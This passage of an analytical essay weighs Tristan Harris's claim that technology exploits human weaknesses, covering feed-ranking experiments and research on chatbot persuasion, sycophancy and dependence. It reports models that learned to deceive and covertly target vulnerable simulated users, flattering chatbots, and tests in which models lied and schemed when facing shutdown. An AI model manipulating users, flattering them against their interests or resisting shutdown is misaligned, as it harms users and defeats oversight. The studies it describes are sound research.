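During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on both platforms, direct evidence that ranking holds attention. Yet they became no less polarized, and they saw more political and untrustworthy content. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users and also found no measurable change in their attitudes.

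Those results count against Harris, but less strongly than Meta suggested at the time. Three months is short compared with a decade of use, and participants still lived among people whose feeds had not changed. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual.

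*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which reordering people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, changed how they felt about the opposing party. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension for ten days. It used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The shift is small, but the researchers compare it to roughly three years of change in the United States.

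The other experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026), assigned active American users to either X's actual ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the ranked feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists whom the ranked feed had introduced. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party. The persistence of the new opinions and follows is the closest thing in the evidence to Harris's idea of a move that cannot be taken back, although people can change their opinions for good reasons and can unfollow accounts.

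Whether any of this exploits a weakness depends on what users want. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about posts the ranked feed had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility to political opponents. Users responded to this material, but when asked, they said they did not prefer the political posts the ranked feed had chosen.

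### Rumours without a ranked feed

Kantrowitz pointed out that conspiracy theories also spread on WhatsApp, which did not rank messages, so ranking cannot fully explain their spread. In reply, Harris also cited Chamath Palihapitiya, a former head of growth at Facebook, who had listed WhatsApp among products that "hack into human vulnerabilities".

One of Harris's own statistics supports Kantrowitz's point. He told the Senate that false news spreads six times faster than true news, citing an MIT study of Twitter. In that study, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) attributed the difference mainly to people, who were more likely to share false stories, perhaps because those stories were more novel. Ranking can amplify this preference, but rumours can also spread through forwarding alone. Harris himself welcomed Twitter's experiment with asking people whether they had read an article before they retweeted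 it, which tries to change what people share without changing the ranking.

### Which weaknesses, and how strongly?

These products most clearly exploit poor self-control. It accounts for roughly a third of use among the adults Allcott and colleagues studied, and for a minority it accounts for more than an hour and a half a day. People spent less time on chronological feeds, which shows that ranking contributes to this, but no experiment described here separates its effect from that of notifications or endless scrolling.

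Feeds also exploit people's quickness to outrage. There is good evidence that they show people more hostile material than they want, but the measured effect on feelings towards opponents is only a couple of points out of a hundred, and several large experiments found no effect. The need for approval is near the centre of Harris's account, but its role is harder to judge because none of these experiments isolated likes or follower counts. Evidence that recommendations turn ordinary viewers into extremists is weaker still, at least since 2019. Harris was therefore right that software could get past people's intentions without being smarter than they were, but exploiting human weaknesses does not drive the three harms to anything like the same degree.

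## How has the claim been applied to chatbots and AI risk?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by March 2023 Harris and Raskin had extended their argument about feeds to the new technology. Unlike a recommendation system, which chooses among things that other people have made, a chatbot writes its own replies, and someone can confide in it for months.

### First and second contact

Harris says that people inside AI companies called him and Raskin in January 2023 to warn that a large jump in AI's abilities was coming and that competition between the companies was out of control. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they heard into a presentation. *The AI Dilemma* called social media humanity's first contact with AI, through the "curation AI" that selects what appears in feeds, and said that "humanity lost" in this contact. The second contact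 is with "creation AI", which generates text, images and voices.

In 2019 Harris was still arguing that technology had already overwhelmed human weaknesses. By 2023 he treated this as settled and used it to warn about AI, although the evidence on social media feeds suggests that they have overwhelmed those weaknesses much less completely than he claimed.

Harris's account of what technology attacks had also changed, from the individual mind in 2019 to mostly language in 2023. Harris and Raskin argued that laws, religions and friendships all depend on language, so persuasive machine-written stories are like a "zero-day vulnerability" in humanity, a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone repairs it. Harari joined them in a New York Times op-ed on 24 March 2023. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, reports their warning that AI could now "hack and manipulate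 the operating system of civilization", and that "we cannot afford to lose again". They proposed no specific laws.

Harris and Raskin returned to human weaknesses when their presentation turned to companionship. They said feeds had set off a race for attention and chatbots would set off a "race to intimacy", which the company whose chatbot became a person's closest confidant would win. They imagined a training game called Alpha Persuade, modelled on AlphaGo, in which two players each receive a secret topic and try to make the other say good things about it. They said software that played this game against itself often enough would become more persuasive than any known human. They also showed a test of Snapchat's new chatbot, in which one of them posed as a 13-year-old and described a planned trip with a man 18 years older. The chatbot replied that it sounded like fun.

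In that case, the chatbot agreed with whatever it read. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The failure was serious, but it differs from the kind Alpha Persuade describes because the chatbot used no visible strategy to win the child over.

In the presentation, Harris and Raskin also predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", because whoever had more computing power would win later ones. The next US presidential election is in 2028.

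### What Harris stresses now

In his April TED talk, *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) used social media as an example of how incentives predict outcomes. He argued that giving everyone powerful AI would probably lead to chaos, and that locking it up in a few companies or governments would probably lead to dystopia. Both predictions assume that people can control AI, which he doubted, citing tests in which models lied and schemed when told they would be shut down. He did not compare human strengths with human weaknesses, and manipulation had a small part in the talk. One of his proposals was to restrict manipulative AI companions for children.

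In November 2025 Harris told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that "we used to call" the AI behind social media humanity's first contact. He added that AI companies are "not racing to provide a chatbot to users" and that their goal is AI that can do every kind of mental work (transcript in The Singju Post, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025). In March 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, he described the Center for Humane Technology's "full pivot" to AI. He said feeds had become "a little baby AI" and listed dangers including job loss, concentrated wealth, surveillance and AI that escapes human control.

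A month later he told Sam Harris, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that the arms race between companies was "the only story that matters". He attributed teenage suicides and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long chatbot use, to a race to "hack human attachment". Around 2015 he had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and was frustrated that the effective altruists worried about hypothetical AI while social media was already running out of control. He now says he "was really wrong later", when AI made so much progress.

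Harris's focus has changed greatly since 2019, when he said that people watching for lost jobs and the singularity had missed an earlier danger, the point at which technology overwhelms human weaknesses. Jobs and loss of control are now among his main subjects, and neither depends on technology reaching that point. A company can replace its staff without manipulating anyone, and an AI that breaks into computer networks may not need to exploit a human weakness. When Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) featured him in October, he was still talking about the race, which he said would change once people feared everyone losing more than they feared losing to a rival.

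Harris still holds that minds are exploitable. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, also transcribed by The Singju Post, he compared the mind to software with backdoors. But he no longer used Kasparov's defeat to illustrate the position of someone watching YouTube, as he had in 2018. He presented it as the first in a series of machine victories that led through Go to military planning, so it illustrated AI overtaking human strengths. He also described persuasion as "a kind of strategy or intellectual task", which implies that a machine that out-persuades people has beaten them at a skill.

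Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, still makes a similar argument. Its piece *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* summarizes the views of Zak Stein, who studies psychological harm from AI. Stein argues that chatbots exploit attachment, the system by which children bond with their parents and adults with one another, which gives companies "a backdoor into the human mind". He says attachment shapes who people are, while attention is about where they look. He worries less about rare psychotic episodes than about millions of people coming to prefer confiding in machines.

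Stein has a good answer to the objection that children have always had teddy bears, which is that a teddy bear never tries to persuade the child that it is real. More speculatively, he hypothesizes that trying for hours to read the mind of something with no mind wears down a person's ability to test reality. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, but these figures do not establish that the companions cause such damage.

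### Persuasion before general intelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI risk, similarly thought that persuasion tools could become powerful before general intelligence arrived. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he asked whether AI could take over without being generally intelligent or having goals of its own. He considered tools ranging from smarter feeds to persuasive chatbots, and suggested that people might even use them on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. But he expected slow progress and improving defences, so he predicted a much milder outcome than checkmate. He expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that societies would get somewhat worse at working out what is true.

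In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) summarizes him as worrying more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

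Neither version has a documented link to Harris. Kokotajlo opened his post with quotations from other writers on AI risk, including Wei Dai, who had listed AI-driven "memetic warfare" among possible disasters. The only clear connection came later, from Harris's side, when the published text of his TED talk recommended *AI 2027*, a scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author.

Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion also requires a machine to outperform the best human persuaders, while Harris's claim requires only that its techniques work on people, as a magician's tricks work on an audience. A machine could therefore cross Harris's threshold and still be a mediocre debater.

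### How two laboratories treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for handling severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, which is close to what Harris calls "checkmate on humanity". In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

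Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Both companies have rules on manipulation, but only Google DeepMind set a capability threshold for it, as it does for dangers such as cyberattacks.

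Google DeepMind has also published a way to test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model used manipulative tactics when researchers prompted it to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behavior. But how often it used those tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting them in a transcript is a poor measure of the model's control over people.

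### Facts or weaknesses?

Harris's voodoo doll metaphor suggests that a persuasive machine would succeed by knowing its target. Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared people a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

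Personalization added less than one point on average. Telling the model to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible made it 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Appeals tailored to people's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction. The density of checkable claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

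This matters for Harris's claim because information can persuade people through their own judgement. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing good evidence has not lost control. The predictive model of each user, which Harris calls a "voodoo doll", contributed very little to the persuasion here.

False information is a different case, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points, and roughly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Someone given more than 20 claims in a conversation of about ten minutes cannot check them all. Harris could fairly call that a weakness, since overloaded short-term memory was the first example he gave Kantrowitz. But the experiments did not distinguish people who weighed the claims from people who gave up and trusted the model.

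One result does resemble his account of trial and error. Training models to pick the reply they predicted would be most persuasive raised their persuasive effect by as much as 51 percent. This required a record of what had worked but no theory of human nature.

Personal data may also matter more in other settings. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, the model's advantage was not statistically significant. The study was far smaller than Hackenburg's and used different topics and a different format, so it qualifies his result but does not overturn it.

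### Learning to please

Research on chatbots trained on their users' approval supports Harris's argument better. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to deceive or manipulate users when doing so improved their ratings. In one conversation, a model encouraged a simulated user who was recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine.

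The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. The manipulation would barely affect an average over all users, and ordinary safety checks might miss it. Adding safety training helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The experiment is a small-scale example of the earlier threshold, since software with modest abilities found a weakness and exploited it only in the users who had it. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can teach a model to do this but doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

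A milder real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Flattery, one of Harris's examples of a human weakness, also affects how people intend to treat others. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, about 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that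 they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

### Distress and dependence in real use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The company reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so the first group would be roughly 560,000 people and the other two roughly 1.2 million each.

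The totals are alarming, but they do not measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using it, and some users may have turned to it because they were already in distress. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without it.

In a four-week experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, whichever kinds they were assigned. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use.

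*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) addresses control more directly. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used automated analysis to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's values with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote whole messages to partners or relatives, which users apparently sent word for word.

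Those rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 77,000 of the first kind daily. The potential for disempowerment rose over the period studied, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others, which would mislead a company that trains its models on user approval. The classification measures only the potential for disempowerment, though. A user who asks for a scripted message and sends it may have delegated a chore, and only the user could say whether the message expressed what they wanted.

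### The suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Tech Policy Press describes the complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

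No court has ruled on these allegations, which describe several kinds of failure. A chatbot that feeds a delusion could be exploiting the user's need for approval, as Harris's argument would predict. Bad medical advice may simply contain errors, and a company can be liable for it without having manipulated anyone.

### Which came first?

In Harris's comparison, technology overwhelms human weaknesses before it overwhelms human strengths, and by late 2026 the second stage had clearly begun. That year, AI models settled two questions that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper,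 signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no closed subspace into itself, apart from the two trivial ones. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

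Harris claims that technology overwhelmed human weaknesses before it surpassed human strengths. He is right about the order if overwhelming weaknesses means exploiting some of them on a large scale, because social media feeds did that years before AI could do research mathematics, though slot machines did it earlier still. The order looks doubtful if overwhelming them means taking control of people. AI has surpassed the best mathematicians on problems they had failed to solve for decades, while researchers still dispute how much control chatbots have over anyone beyond a vulnerable minority.

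Altman's version is harder to judge. Mathematical ability is not general intelligence, so superhuman persuasion could still arrive first. GPT-4 beat ordinary debaters when it had personal data, but this does not show that it could beat the best human persuaders. In Hackenburg's experiments, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points in persuasion. Mathematics may be easier to train for because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing persuasion requires waiting to see whether someone changes their mind.
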